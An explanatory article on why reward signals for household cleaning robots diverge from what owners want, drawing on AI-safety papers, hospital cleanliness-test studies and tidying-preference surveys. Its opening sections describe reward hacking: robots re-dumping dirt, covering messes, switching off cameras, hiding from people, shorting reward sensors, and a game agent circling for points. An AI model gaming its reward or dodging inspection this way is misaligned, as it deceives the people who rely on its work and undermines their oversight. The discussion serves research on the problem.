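# Reward models and uncertain objectives for house-cleaning robots

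## The cleaning robot and the problem it illustrates

A household robot that learns from experience needs a signal that separates good work from bad. A chess program gets this signal from the rules, which define the result of every game as a win, a loss or a draw. Housework has no equivalent rules, and people disagree about what counts as a clean room. Dirt also collects where cameras can't see it, and nobody wants to inspect the kitchen each time a robot wipes the counter. AI researchers have used the cleaning robot to illustrate this problem since at least the 1990s.

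A person tells a robot with a camera, a vacuum and a mop to clean the living room. The *objective* is what that person actually wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it senses. For example, the policy might have it drive forward in response to one camera image and bumper reading, and lower the mop in response to another. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a training program adjusts the policy by trial and error. The robot's actions produce a number called the *reward*, and the program makes actions that led to high rewards more likely in future. The aim is to make the total reward as large as possible. Nothing in this procedure refers to the objective, so when the two conflict, training pushes the policy toward higher reward rather than toward what the person wants.

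Designers have to decide what to compute the reward from. Usually they pick a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for the objective, such as the weight of dirt in the bin or the number of stains the camera detects. They can also build a *reward model*, a program trained on sensor data, usually video, and human judgements until it can output a reward by itself. This is useful because people can often recognise a clean room without being able to write down a formula for one. But the reward model's output is still a stand-in for what the household wants, and it can be wrong in ways that a formula cannot.

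### From the dirty floor to the office robot

The classic version of the problem comes from "Intelligent Agents", the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). Russell and Norvig consider how to score an agent (anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them) whose job is to vacuum a floor. A plausible measure is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A more sophisticated one would also count electricity and noise. In a footnote, they warn that a clever agent scored on dirt alone will bring in a fresh load every morning and quickly clean it up. In the book's 2010 edition, the agent instead dumps the dirt it has collected and collects it again.

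Suppose a robot scores one point for each gram of dirt it collects, and the floor holds 50 grams. A robot that cleans the floor once scores 50. A robot that cleans it, empties its bin onto the carpet and repeats the cycle nine more times scores 500, but leaves the floor no cleaner than the first robot. Training on this reward will favour the second policy if the robot ever tries it.

The obvious fix is to reward the robot for a clean floor instead of for the dirt it picks up. Russell and Norvig agree that cleanliness is what one really wants to measure, but add that measuring it takes more effort than weighing dirt. They want an outside observer to set the standard, because some agents could not judge their own performance and others would delude themselves about it.

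*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) takes up this difficulty with the example of a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office using common cleaning tools. Suppose its designers reward the state of the room, and the robot's camera is the only source of information about that state. The reward then depends on how many messes the robot sees, so the robot can get the reward by disabling its camera or covering messes with something opaque. If people point out new messes as they notice them, the robot can hide whenever people are around. If the designers go back to rewarding each mess cleaned, the robot can make messes to clean, which is the problem described in the 1995 footnote.

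The camera tricks work because sensors or human inspectors register only part of the true state of the room, a limitation called *partial observability*. Amodei and colleagues point out that, in principle, there is always a reward based only on actions and observations that matches the true objective, but that it is often too complicated to use. Simply capping the reward does not help either, because a robot with its camera off reaches the cap at once.

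The failure in their bleach example has a different cause. A designer notices that the robot's success in cleaning the office ordinarily rises with the amount of bleach it uses, and so bases the reward on bleach use. The robot can then increase its reward by using more bleach than it needs or pouring it down the drain, even though its sensor may be perfectly accurate. Bleach use tracked cleaning because the robot used bleach to clean, but that link can break once bleach use itself is rewarded. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks success well may stop doing so when someone tries to raise it.

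These are all cases of *reward hacking*, which means getting high reward in a way that does not serve the objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title as the name for the same behaviour. The behaviour is not specific to cleaning. *Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, describes a delivery robot that throws all the mail in the garbage and so has no undelivered mail.

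The office robot was hypothetical. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper, called the problems minor at the time but important for future systems. By the end of that year, a trained program had done something similar. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. But the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

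The boat is good evidence for the bleach problem, in which an agent exploits a flawed measure of success. It provides little evidence about the closed-eyes problem, in which a robot avoids seeing the mess, because the game reported its score without error and the agent could not interfere with the scoring. A robot in a real room faces both problems.

### Three ways to check a room

A slower, more thorough measure could avoid the sort of trouble that quick ones invite. The ideal that Amodei and colleagues describe is the user's own judgment of the robot's work after inspecting the room closely for several hours. This would reveal the mess under the rug and the phone in the trash, but it would take far too long to use as a training signal. At three hours each, inspections of a thousand practice runs would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, and a thousand runs is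 not many for reinforcement learning.

The next level down is to ask the person, "Is the room clean?" This takes seconds, and the answer usually agrees with what a long inspection would have found, but the person only glances at the room and won't see dirt behind the sofa. An automatic check for visible dirt on the floor takes even less effort because it needs no person. However, it will pass a room with a greasy counter and a bad smell, and it can't detect whether the robot threw out something valuable. Each level takes less effort than the one above it but is a less reliable measure of what the household wants.

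Amodei and colleagues propose using all three levels together. In their scheme, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the robot receives its real reward on only a small fraction of runs, but its designers judge it by that reward on all of them. From the few detailed inspections, the robot could learn that the answer to the quick question predicts the inspector's verdict, and later that the dirt check does too. It could then get most of its practice from these easier signals. Hiding a mess under the rug would bring no advantage, because the user would look pleased but that reaction would no longer predict the real reward, on which the robot is judged.

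That last step assumes that the true evaluation, though rare, is reliable, so the inspector will look under the rug. If the detailed inspection misses the same things as the quick glance, the robot has no reason to avoid hiding dirt there.

The first method the paper lists for carrying out the scheme is to train a reward model, which predicts the reward from the state of the room, and use it on the runs that nobody inspected, giving its predictions less weight where it is less certain. Its output is an *evaluated reward*, one that comes from a person or program inspecting the result, rather than one that a computer reads directly from the state of the world. The paper also warns that "clean" is an abstract concept that a neural network will probably have to learn, and that a learned reward may be far too high for some unusual inputs, which a policy has many chances to encounter during training.

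### The vacuum that drove backwards

There is also a story about a real robot vacuum, a Roomba, whose owner connected it to a neural network, hoping it would learn to get around without bumping into things. The reward went up with speed and down whenever its bumper sensors detected a collision. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that Victoria Krakovna maintains, traces the story to a Twitter post by a user named Custard Smingleigh and credits a Tumblr blog with passing it on. The post's ID number encodes its time, just after midnight UTC on 8 November 2018. The quoted report is three sentences long, and the list provides no video, code or measurements with it. The report is one person's account and does not include how long the machine trained, how often it reversed into the furniture, or whether anyone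 else saw it happen.

The story is technically plausible. *RoombaNet*, a project page on a server of MIT's computer science laboratory, describes a small Linux computer that rides on a Roomba, reads its sensors and drives it. The builder used the device to control the robot with a neural network. The list also includes a similar but better-documented case, from a 2004 paper by Peter Vamplew on Lego robots. Vamplew's robot had three actions (turn left, turn right, go forward) and received reward for staying on a marked path. It learned to creep backwards along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns, which let it avoid the curve. The robot's sensors were too limited for a reward based on its position, so the fix was to add a reward for moving forward.

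The Roomba story illustrates the argument even if some detail is wrong. The owner knew they wanted a machine that did not hit things, but the front bumper registered only some of the collisions, and the reward covered only those.

### What the household wants, and whether it got it

Two different things can be uncertain when a robot finishes a room, and the examples so far have mixed them.

One thing the robot is uncertain about is what the household wants. Amodei and colleagues describe an office robot that should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray cellphone. Only the owner knows the value of many other objects, such as a receipt, a child's drawing or a single earring. The robot can ask people whether they have lost anything, but not very often. The same uncertainty arises in another of their examples, where a robot knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster,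 and its designer never told it that the vase mattered. A sharper camera would not help in either case, since the robot could already see the phone and the vase.

A second uncertainty is whether the robot has achieved what the household wants. One of the Roomba's designers explains in Nautilus' *Don't Fear the Robot* that around the year 2000 a position-sensing system would have added more than $1,000 to the machine's cost, so the team had to make it clean without knowing where it was. Even if an owner had stated their wishes in full, the vacuum would have had no map of the floor it had covered. Sensors can also fail in ways that increase the robot's reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that discovers it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower. Talking more with the owner would not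 fix either problem, but better sensors or a person checking in on the robot might.

A reward model tends to blur disagreements about the objective with differences in observation. Suppose two people watch the same video of a kitchen and only one marks it "not clean". That person may have stricter standards, which would be a disagreement about the objective, or may have noticed a smear that the other missed, which would be a difference in observation. Either way, the training data contains the same label, and no one can tell from the finished model's score for a new kitchen which of the two produced it.

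Several kinds of study provide evidence on these questions, but most address only part of the problem. Measurement studies compare quick tests of surface cleanliness with slower, more reliable ones to estimate how often a dirty surface passes the quick test. They deal almost entirely with uncertainty about whether a surface is clean. Surveys and user studies address uncertainty about what people want by asking them what counts as tidy and measuring how far they agree, though people's answers on a questionnaire may differ from what they would say on coming home to the room. Tests on recorded video compare a reward model's scores with human labels. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but the footage is fixed. During training, a policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, so a model that is accurate on the footage may become less accurate.

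A proof can establish what follows from stated assumptions for any robot. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a household robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean, and concludes that a proxy must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise. The paper concedes that its definitions are conservative, which weakens the conclusion, and a proof cannot show how often reward gaming occurs in real homes. Training experiments test the problem most directly, because they actually optimise a policy against a reward. Many run in a simulator, which records the true state of the room, so researchers can compare the reward with what happened. Robots in use encounter the real carpets, pets and owners that a simulator leaves out, but a home usually has no independent record of how clean the room was, so the evidence comes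 from the robot's own sensors or from whoever happens to look.

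## Measurement studies: how well tests detect a clean surface

Hospitals have studied cleanliness tests most closely, because a bed rail that looks clean can still infect the next patient. They can also check quick tests against laboratory results, and these comparisons give a rough idea of how well a glance or a camera image indicates cleanliness.

Hospital inspectors mainly use four tests, and each detects something different. In *visual inspection*, a person looks for soil such as dust, hair or stains. This is quick and needs no materials, but it misses bacteria and thin films of residue.

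In the *fluorescent marker* test, an inspector dabs a nearly invisible gel on chosen spots, then shines an ultraviolet lamp on them after the cleaners have left. If a dot is gone, something has wiped that spot. The test does not measure dirt, and each dot is only about a centimetre wide. Hung, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of human factors engineering approach to improve environmental cleaning and disinfection*, note that a leftover dot does not prove that the cleaners missed the area next to it.

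An *ATP swab* picks up organic residue. ATP (adenosine triphosphate) is a molecule that carries energy in living cells, and traces of blood, mucus and food also contain it. An enzyme in the test kit makes the ATP glow, and a handheld meter measures the brightness in relative light units (RLU) almost at once. The meter can't distinguish live bacteria from dead ones, or bacteria from food residue. It can also give a low reading on a dangerous surface. Santella, Donato and colleagues (2025), in *Clean to Prevent, Monitor to Protect*, point out that the spores of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals, contain very little ATP.

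*Culture* detects living bacteria. A technician swabs the surface or presses a plate of nutrient jelly onto it, keeps the plate warm for a day or two, and counts the colonies that grow, each of which is a colony-forming unit (CFU). Researchers usually treat culture as the standard for judging the other three tests, although it misses viruses and any bacteria that won't grow on the plate. It is also too slow for routine use, since the next patient may have moved in before the result arrives.

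### Twenty rooms in Boston

Snyder, Holyoak and colleagues (2013), in *Effectiveness of visual inspection compared with non-microbiologic methods*, applied all four tests to the same surfaces in a Boston teaching hospital. Before a patient moved in, they put a dot on each of 15 frequently touched surfaces in the room and its bathroom, including the bed rail, the call button and the toilet flush handle. After the patient left and the cleaners finished, two trained observers checked the dots and looked for dust, tape, hair, moisture or anything else on each surface. They then swabbed neighbouring patches for ATP and for culture. A surface failed the visual test if it had any visible soil, and the dot test if any of the dot remained. The cleaners did not know about the study. The team marked 50 rooms but could test only 20, because new patients moved into the others too quickly.

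This produced 290 surfaces with all four results. The team had decided in advance to count a surface as clean if its culture grew no more than five colonies, and 209 surfaces (72 percent) met that standard. Each quick test passed fewer than 209. In the table, sensitivity is the share of culture-clean surfaces that passed the quick test, and specificity is the share of contaminated surfaces that failed it.

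| Test | Surfaces that passed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Passes that were clean by culture | Failures that were contaminated by culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 57% | 60% | 52% | 76% | 34% |
| Fluorescent marker | 49% | 51% | 56% | 75% | 31% |
| ATP swab | 66% | 70% | 44% | 77% | 37% |

If surfaces were passed or failed at random, sensitivity and specificity would add up to about 100 percent. Here they add up to 112 percent for visual inspection, 107 for the marker and 115 for ATP, so none of the three did much better than chance.

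Before an inspector looks at one of these surfaces, the chance that it is clean by culture is 72 percent. Of the 165 surfaces that looked clean, 126, or 76 percent, were clean by culture, so passing visual inspection raises the chance by only four points. The other 39 were contaminated, so the observers passed nearly half of the 81 contaminated surfaces. If they had chosen 165 surfaces at random, about 46 contaminated ones would have passed.

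Failing visual inspection was not much more informative than passing it. Of the 125 surfaces that looked dirty, 83 were clean by culture. Not all 83 were mistakes, because dust and old tape are dirt even if nothing grows on them, and a patient may well object to hair on the chair. The two tests measure different things, so which one matters depends on the objective.

The gap was especially wide for some surfaces. Only 9 of 20 bed rails passed visual inspection, yet bed rails averaged 1.5 colonies. Toilet flush handles passed 16 of 19 inspections and averaged 134 colonies, although a few very dirty handles probably account for much of that average. A robot rewarded for how surfaces look would spend more time on the bed rails than on the flush handles.

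These figures are relevant to the scheme of Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot uses a few careful inspections to learn how well a quick check predicts the real result. Hospitals have considered similar combinations. *Hospital cleaning*, a review of the field, describes a food-industry approach that starts with a visual check, adds a rapid test for organic soil, and then takes bacterial samples. If the real reward were based on bacterial culture and the robot practised in these Boston rooms, it would learn that a visual pass is very weak evidence of a clean surface, and it would have almost no quick signal left to practise on.

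The paper defines a clean surface as one with an ATP reading above 250 RLU, whereas the usual rule is 250 or below. The results only make sense under the usual rule. The median reading was 130.5, so at most half the surfaces could have passed under the rule as printed, yet 66 percent were reported as passing.

The study was small and took place in one hospital. The two observers settled their disagreements by discussion, and the paper does not report how often they disagreed. The ATP and culture swabs came from adjacent patches, so some of the mismatch between their results may reflect real differences over a few centimetres.

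A larger study found a similarly weak link between how clean a surface looks and how much bacteria it carries. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of visual inspection, practices observation and aerobic colony count*, took 569 samples in an intensive care unit in Taiwan. Of these, 90.5 percent passed the culture test and 73.3 percent passed visual inspection. The correlation between the two results was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also watched the cleaners at work and judged that they had followed the procedure on 47.1 percent of surfaces. Following the procedure predicted the culture result slightly better than visual inspection did, with a correlation of 0.23.

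### Why a later review prefers ATP

Snyder and colleagues concluded that visual inspection was at least as good as the marker and the ATP swab, cheaper than either, and closer to what patients notice. But Kotsiou, Gouta and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *The role of ATP bioluminescence in monitoring surface hygiene in hospital settings*, that ATP testing "consistently outperforms visual inspection".

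Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of standard. The Boston team checked every test against culture. Much of the review's evidence comes from surfaces that looked clean but gave a high ATP reading, such as nearly 40 percent of more than 1,200 surfaces in 11 Australian hospitals. When the ATP reading defines what is dirty, any disagreement between the two methods counts as an error in visual inspection. The review also covers objects that are hard to inspect by eye, such as the narrow channels inside endoscopes, and it includes only studies that used ATP as a main method.

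The choice of standard doesn't explain everything. Kotsiou and colleagues also cite a 2013 comparison by Luick and colleagues, which found both ATP and the marker more accurate than visual inspection when culture was the standard. Santella and colleagues cite the Boston study as proof that visual inspection is inadequate, with a sensitivity of "only 60–70%" against objective measures. But the study itself reported a sensitivity of 60 percent for visual inspection and 70 percent for ATP, both measured against culture.

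More recent experiments suggest that ATP is a poor guide to the number of living bacteria on an already cleaned surface. Silva, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Cleaning and disinfection in neonatal intensive care units*, compared ATP with culture on six kinds of surface in two Brazilian units over three phases, giving 36 correlations, each based on about eight pairs of readings. Only two were statistically significant, roughly the number expected by chance, and one of those was negative, with more bacteria where the ATP reading was lower. The paper warns against relying on visual inspection alone but gives no accuracy figures for it, so it doesn't show whether ATP or visual inspection is better.

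Matos, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison between two methods of cleaning and disinfection of digital pulse oximeters*, contaminated finger-clip oxygen meters with bacteria and then disinfected 36 of them. Typical ATP readings were around 50 RLU on the disinfected devices and roughly 1,800 to 3,000 RLU on the untreated ones. But among the disinfected devices, the median was 49 RLU both for those that met the study's standard of a 99.99 percent reduction in bacteria and for those that did not, so the ATP swab could not show whether a device had been disinfected well enough.

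ATP can still be useful for managing cleaners. Ziegler, Babcock and colleagues (2021), in *Stopping Hospital Infections with Environmental Services (SHINE)*, tried ATP and the fluorescent marker in turn in six American intensive care units. Staff got the results immediately and recleaned any surface that failed. During the ATP periods, patients picked up drug-resistant organisms at a rate about 11 percent lower than in the comparison periods, while the marker made no statistically significant difference. The trial's abstract reports six units and no comparison with visual inspection, although Kotsiou and colleagues describe it as making that comparison in 12 units. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving cleaners ATP feedback, but it doesn't show that ATP works better than visual inspection.

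Snyder and colleagues found that the marker gel was not completely invisible, and they warned that cleaners who learn about the test may wipe the dots without cleaning the rest any better. This would be Goodhart's law applied to people. Sometimes, though, dot removal has improved along with the real goal. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that in an Australian trial the share of dots removed rose from about 25 percent to 65 percent, and infections fell by 35 percent. Mitchell's *An environmental cleaning bundle and health-care-associated infections in hospitals (REACH)* reports another trial, in which the share of touch points cleaned rose from 55 to 76 percent in bathrooms and from 64 to 86 percent in bedrooms. The results looked promising for one resistant bacterium, but not every infection rate changed significantly. Both trials tried to improve the cleaning as a whole, so neither shows what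 would happen if cleaners worked only to remove the dots, which is closer to what reinforcement learning does with a proxy.

### Five colonies or sixty

Culturing a surface gives a colony count, but someone still has to decide which count is low enough to call the surface clean. In the Boston study, a limit of zero colonies would have reduced the share of surfaces classed as clean from 72 percent to 37 percent.

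Published limits vary widely. *Improving Cleaning and Disinfection of High-Touch Surfaces in Intensive Care* traces a common one to Dancer and colleagues, who suggested fewer than 5 CFU per square centimetre as a starting point and fewer than 2.5 as a better goal. An Italian authority sets the limit for intensive care at 50 colonies on a 24-square-centimetre plate. For operating rooms, *Surveillance of Environmental and Procedural Measures of Infection Control* uses guidelines under which a plate should have no more than 5 colonies, though up to 15 is acceptable. A plate with 40 colonies would therefore meet the Italian limit for intensive care but far exceed the limit for operating rooms.

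Silva and colleagues used the 2.5 limit, which allows just under 60 colonies on their plates. Snyder and colleagues allowed five colonies from a patch of about the same size. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Snyder's team expected its simple swabs to pick up fewer bacteria than a plate would. Still, the meaning of "clean by culture" varies between studies.

In the oximeter experiment, the success rate depended heavily on the definition of effective disinfection. Of the 36 treated devices, 33 percent were effectively disinfected if that meant no growth, 36 percent if it meant removing 99.99 percent of the bacteria, and 72 percent if it meant leaving fewer than 1,000.

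ATP limits are just as unsettled. Santella and colleagues found pass marks from 50 to 500 RLU for the same kinds of surface. Silva and colleagues found that the limits that best matched their cultures were 28 in one unit and 38 in the other, far below the usual 250. They used the same make of meter as the Boston team, whose surfaces had a median of 130.5, so most of those surfaces would have failed at a limit of 28. Some hospitals also have a rule for the whole room. The emergency department in *Assessing and upgrading the cleanliness of the emergency department* counts an area as clean enough when 7 of 10 fluorescent dots are gone.

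A reward model trained on any of these tests would reproduce the test's pass mark as well as its errors. The choice of pass mark for a kitchen depends partly on how much risk the household will accept.

### Counting stain pixels

Researchers who build cleaning robots often use a camera and count the pixels that look dirty. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Push-Wiper*, describe a robot arm that cleans ketchup and peanut butter off a table with a sponge. Their cleaning score is the percentage of stain pixels that disappear:

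cleaning score = (1 − stain pixels after ÷ stain pixels before) × 100

If a stain covers 20,000 pixels before cleaning and 2,000 afterwards, the score is 90. If the sponge spreads it to 24,000 pixels, the score is −20. In the experiments, a sponge that swept back and forth over the whole area averaged only 11 on peanut butter, and some runs smeared the stain over more pixels than it had covered before. The robot instead pushes the stain inward in short strokes, scraping its sponge clean after each one. It averaged 90 over both foods, against 33 for the back-and-forth method.

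The score measures the area a stain covers, not how much food is left. A thick heap of peanut butter covers fewer pixels than a thin smear of the same weight, so some of the robot's high score may come from piling up the food. A final stage of dabbing, rinsing and wiping removes the heap, but the main comparison did not include this stage. In a smaller test, adding it raised the average score from 89 to 99.

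The scoring of solid objects shows the same problem more clearly. Lu and colleagues put five black disks on the table and gave the robot a score of 100 if it pushed them into one connected group, and 0 if it did not. The robot scored 100 in all ten trials, with every disk still on the table. This was a reasonable test of whether the robot could gather things, since a sponge can't pick up a disk, but the score has the same name as the percentage of stain removed. If a designer used it as a reward, the robot would push rubbish into a pile and leave it there.

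Kowalewski, Hajjafar and colleagues (2025) also counted stained pixels in *SCCRUB*. Their soft robot arm scrubbed surfaces with a spinning brush, and a person wetted the surfaces beforehand and rinsed them afterwards. On a glass plate with burnt-on ketchup, the count fell from 575,188 to 1,624, a reduction of 99.7 percent. Wetting and rinsing a similar plate without scrubbing removed only about a third of the stain. On a toilet seat smeared with blueberry preserve, the reduction was 99.8 percent with scrubbing and about 61 percent without. The brush therefore removed most of the stain that wetting and rinsing alone would have left.

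The software counted a pixel on the plate as ketchup if it was red enough and more red than green or blue. It would therefore miss a clear film of grease, and probably a spot that had burnt black. On the toilet seat, it counted any pixel that was dark enough. The researchers left out a strip around the edge of each object because the glass carried a red tint to the plate's rim and shadows fell along the edges of the seat. This avoided false alarms, but food left in those strips would not have affected the score.

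Neither team tested for bacteria, and neither score includes damage. Lu and colleagues warn that scrubbing can scratch a surface, but a robot that removed a table's finish along with the ketchup would still get a full score, as long as the software didn't classify the scratches as stains. The scores also omit dirt outside the camera's view, such as a splash on the wall behind the table.

### A robot that learns how a stain responds

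Two stains that look the same can need different treatment because one is fresh and the other has dried on. *Adaptive Surface Cleaning under Uncertain Cleaning Response* (Li and Holladay, 2026) describes a planner for this situation. It divides the surface into a grid and estimates each square's dirtiness and "stickiness", which is roughly the force needed for wiping to be effective. The camera measures the dirt, but the planner has to infer the stickiness from the results of wiping.

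Suppose the planner predicts that each pass will remove half of the remaining stain, so a quarter should be left after two passes. If the camera shows that 80 percent is still there, the planner raises its estimate of stickiness for that square and may have the robot press harder or wipe more times. If more comes off than predicted, it lowers the estimate. The planner also stores the uncertainty of each estimate, which determines how much one surprising result can change that estimate.

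This method accounts for uncertainty about how the dirt will respond, but not about whether it is gone. Li and Holladay assume that the camera's score has no noise and is zero exactly when a square is clean. The hospital studies give good reason to doubt that assumption outside a simulator. If a thin film of grease scored zero, the planner would treat the job as finished. The planner also penalizes heavier wiping, which discourages needless force, but it doesn't keep track of scratches.

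So far the planner has run only in simulation, on a grid of 64 by 64 squares, and the simulator does not model how sticky a stain is. The paper's one example, of eight rounds of cleaning, shows that the planner can adjust its plan as the stain shrinks. It is still unknown whether the planner's estimates of stickiness would be right for real dried food.

### Grit and grams

Robot vacuums usually can't rely on camera images to find dirt, because fine dust hardly shows on a carpet. Some instead have a dirt sensor in the path of the incoming air. One common type detects the impacts of grit, and the robot goes over the same patch again when there are many. The sensor is cheap and works in the dark, but it measures the dirt entering the machine, not the dirt left on the floor. If the impacts stop, the carpet may be clean, or the remaining dirt may be too deep in the pile for the suction to lift.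 The sensor also barely registers soft fluff, and it can't detect sticky juice stains or crumbs in places the robot never reaches, such as under a sofa.

In the standard dust-pickup test for vacuums, laboratory technicians spread a known weight of test dust over a set area of floor, run the machine, and weigh what it has collected. If they put down 50 grams and the robot picks up 40, it scores 80 percent. The comparison between machines is fair because each one faces the same dust on the same floor. The score does not cover germs, stains or carpet wear, and a result from a test area without furniture is weak evidence of how well the robot gets around a crowded living room.

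The test also depends on knowing how much dust was there at the start. At home nobody weighs the dirt before the robot starts, so the only weight available is that of the dirt in the bin, which is the measure Russell and Norvig warned about.

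## Surveys and user studies: what people count as tidy

Even perfect sensors for dirt and germs could not determine whether a clean mug belongs on the counter or in the cabinet, or whether anyone still wants the newspaper on the sofa, because the answers depend on the people who live in the home. Researchers have therefore asked people, mostly online, where household objects should go, and then tested how well a program can predict their answers.

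### Which groceries share a shelf

In *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015), Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues asked 1,284 people whether they would put pairs of groceries, drawn from 22 common items, on the same shelf. The answers were 48 percent "no", 29 percent "maybe" and 23 percent "yes". People tended to put pepper with the spices and to keep candy away from the olive oil, but they disagreed about many other pairs.

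The researchers predicted one person's answers from other people's with *collaborative filtering*, a technique that online shops use to recommend products. They scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, and computed:

predicted score = average of all answers + pair's tendency + person's tendency + match between person and pair

The average of all answers was about 0.375. Suppose pancakes and honey are an average pair, so their tendency is 0, and two new people both say "yes" slightly more often than most, which adds 0.05. One of them stores foods together if they go together in a meal, so the match term adds 0.5 and the total of 0.925 rounds to "yes". The other sorts food by its packaging, so the match term subtracts 0.3 and the total of 0.125 rounds to "no". The program learns the terms from the answers, so nobody has to describe the two habits to it.

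Given 20 of a person's answers, the program predicted their other answers with an F-score of 0.63, compared with 0.45 for predicting the average answer for everyone. An F-score combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Given 12 answers, the program was exactly right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the average answer. Both methods confused "yes" with "no" only about 2.5 percent of the time, so nearly all the improvement came from distinguishing "maybe" from "yes" or "no".

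In a smaller test, 15 people sorted 26 toys into as many as six boxes. Some put all the building blocks together, while others put the car-shaped blocks in a separate box. The program reproduced a person's complete arrangement 80 percent of the time, but only when it was given that person's choices for 300 of the 325 pairs of toys. Its training data came from 750 artificial users, which the researchers created by sampling the same 15 people's answers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the program would work for other people.

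### Ten opinions about a salt shaker

Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022), in *Housekeep*, extended the question from one shelf to a whole house. They showed 372 online workers an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, with a list of the furniture and appliances in that room. The workers sorted the list into places where the object might be before tidying, places where it would be afterwards, and places where nobody would expect it. Ten people answered for each combination of 268 kinds of object and 17 kinds of room.

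Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the agreement that guessing alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

About 90 percent of the Housekeep data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, which usually means a kappa between about 0.2 and 0.6. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If people agree 70 percent of the time and chance would give 50 percent, kappa is 0.4. The Housekeep result overstates the agreement because the researchers first kept only the eight most similar answers out of every ten. People agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment than about fruit, medicines and packaged food, which can go in a cabinet, on a counter or in the refrigerator.

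The benchmark built on these answers counts a place as correct if more than half of the workers chose it. If six out of ten put the salt shaker in the cabinet, a robot that does the same gets full marks, even though the other four would have put it somewhere else. Kant and colleagues also report a softer score, which would be 0.6 here. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) instead turns the same data into a single imaginary user, for whom the most popular place is the only right answer. Each test question offers eight places, and up to four of the wrong ones are places that some workers had accepted. This simplifies scoring, but a program can lose marks for a choice that a real household would be happy with.

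The wording of the question also limits the results. Workers said where an object was likely to be in a clean house, so their answers are closer to a description of custom than of their own kitchens. They also had to assume that plates were clean and packaged food was unopened, so the data does not cover dirty plates or opened food.

### A rule from four garments

A robot that works for one household doesn't need the majority's opinion if it can learn that household's habits. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) gave a large language model a few examples of where one user puts things and had it write a general rule. For instance, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The model wrote the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes go in the closet, then chose the drawer for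 a beige shirt.

The four examples fit just as well if this household hangs its dark shirts in the closet and keeps everything else in the drawer.

| Garment | Model's rule | Household's habit |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow shirt (example) | drawer | drawer |
| White socks (example) | drawer | drawer |
| Dark purple shirt (example) | closet | closet |
| Black shirt (example) | closet | closet |
| Beige shirt (new) | drawer | drawer |
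| Black socks (new) | closet | drawer |

The black socks end up in the wrong place because none of the examples included dark socks. One example with dark socks would have shown where they belong, and asking the owner or looking inside the drawer might have too.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios, each with two example objects for every storage place. The language model put 91.2 percent of new objects where the scenario said they belonged. Without examples, relying on common sense, it placed 45.6 percent correctly. With rules written by a person, it placed 97.5 percent correctly, so most of its mistakes came from the rules it wrote. Sometimes it merely listed the example objects, which didn't help it place new ones, or merged the top and bottom drawers into "drawers". On a real robot, the system put away 85 percent of 240 objects correctly.

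The researchers also showed 40 people from their own institutions the example placements and two ways of placing the new objects, and asked which fitted the examples better. The participants chose the language model's placements 47 percent of the time and an older method's 19 percent of the time, and otherwise called it a tie. Their choices matched the benchmark's own answers 82 percent of the time, or 95 percent if a tie never counts as a mismatch. This is good evidence that people read the examples in much the same way, but it doesn't show that they would want their own clothes sorted like that.

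### When households differ and when one person does

A robot may be able to learn despite differences between households. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to arrange objects in a virtual kitchen and living room and then rate statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". The answers supported four separate reasons for putting an object somewhere: it fits the space, it is easy to reach, it belongs with similar things, or people would expect to find it there. The researchers scored each reason and added the scores, weighted by how much the person cared about each reason.

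Suppose a mug beside the kettle scores 0.9 for convenience and 0.5 for custom, while a mug in the cabinet scores 0.4 and 0.9. For someone who gives convenience a weight of 0.8 and custom 0.2, the kettle spot scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.50. For someone with the opposite weights, the cabinet scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.58. A robot that knows both people's weights can satisfy each of them. Fashae and colleagues let their planning program place each object only once, partly to stop it from collecting reward by placing the same object repeatedly, much as Russell and Norvig's vacuum could collect reward by dumping its dirt.

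Inconsistency within one person is harder to deal with. Suppose someone puts the mug in the cabinet seven days out of ten and leaves it on the counter the other three, for no reason the robot can detect. However much data it has, a program can do no better than predict the cabinet every day and be right 70 percent of the time. This hardly matters if the person is happy with either place, because the robot can use the cabinet every day. But if they call the same counter tidy on Monday and messy on Thursday, their labels contradict each other, and no reward model can match all of them.

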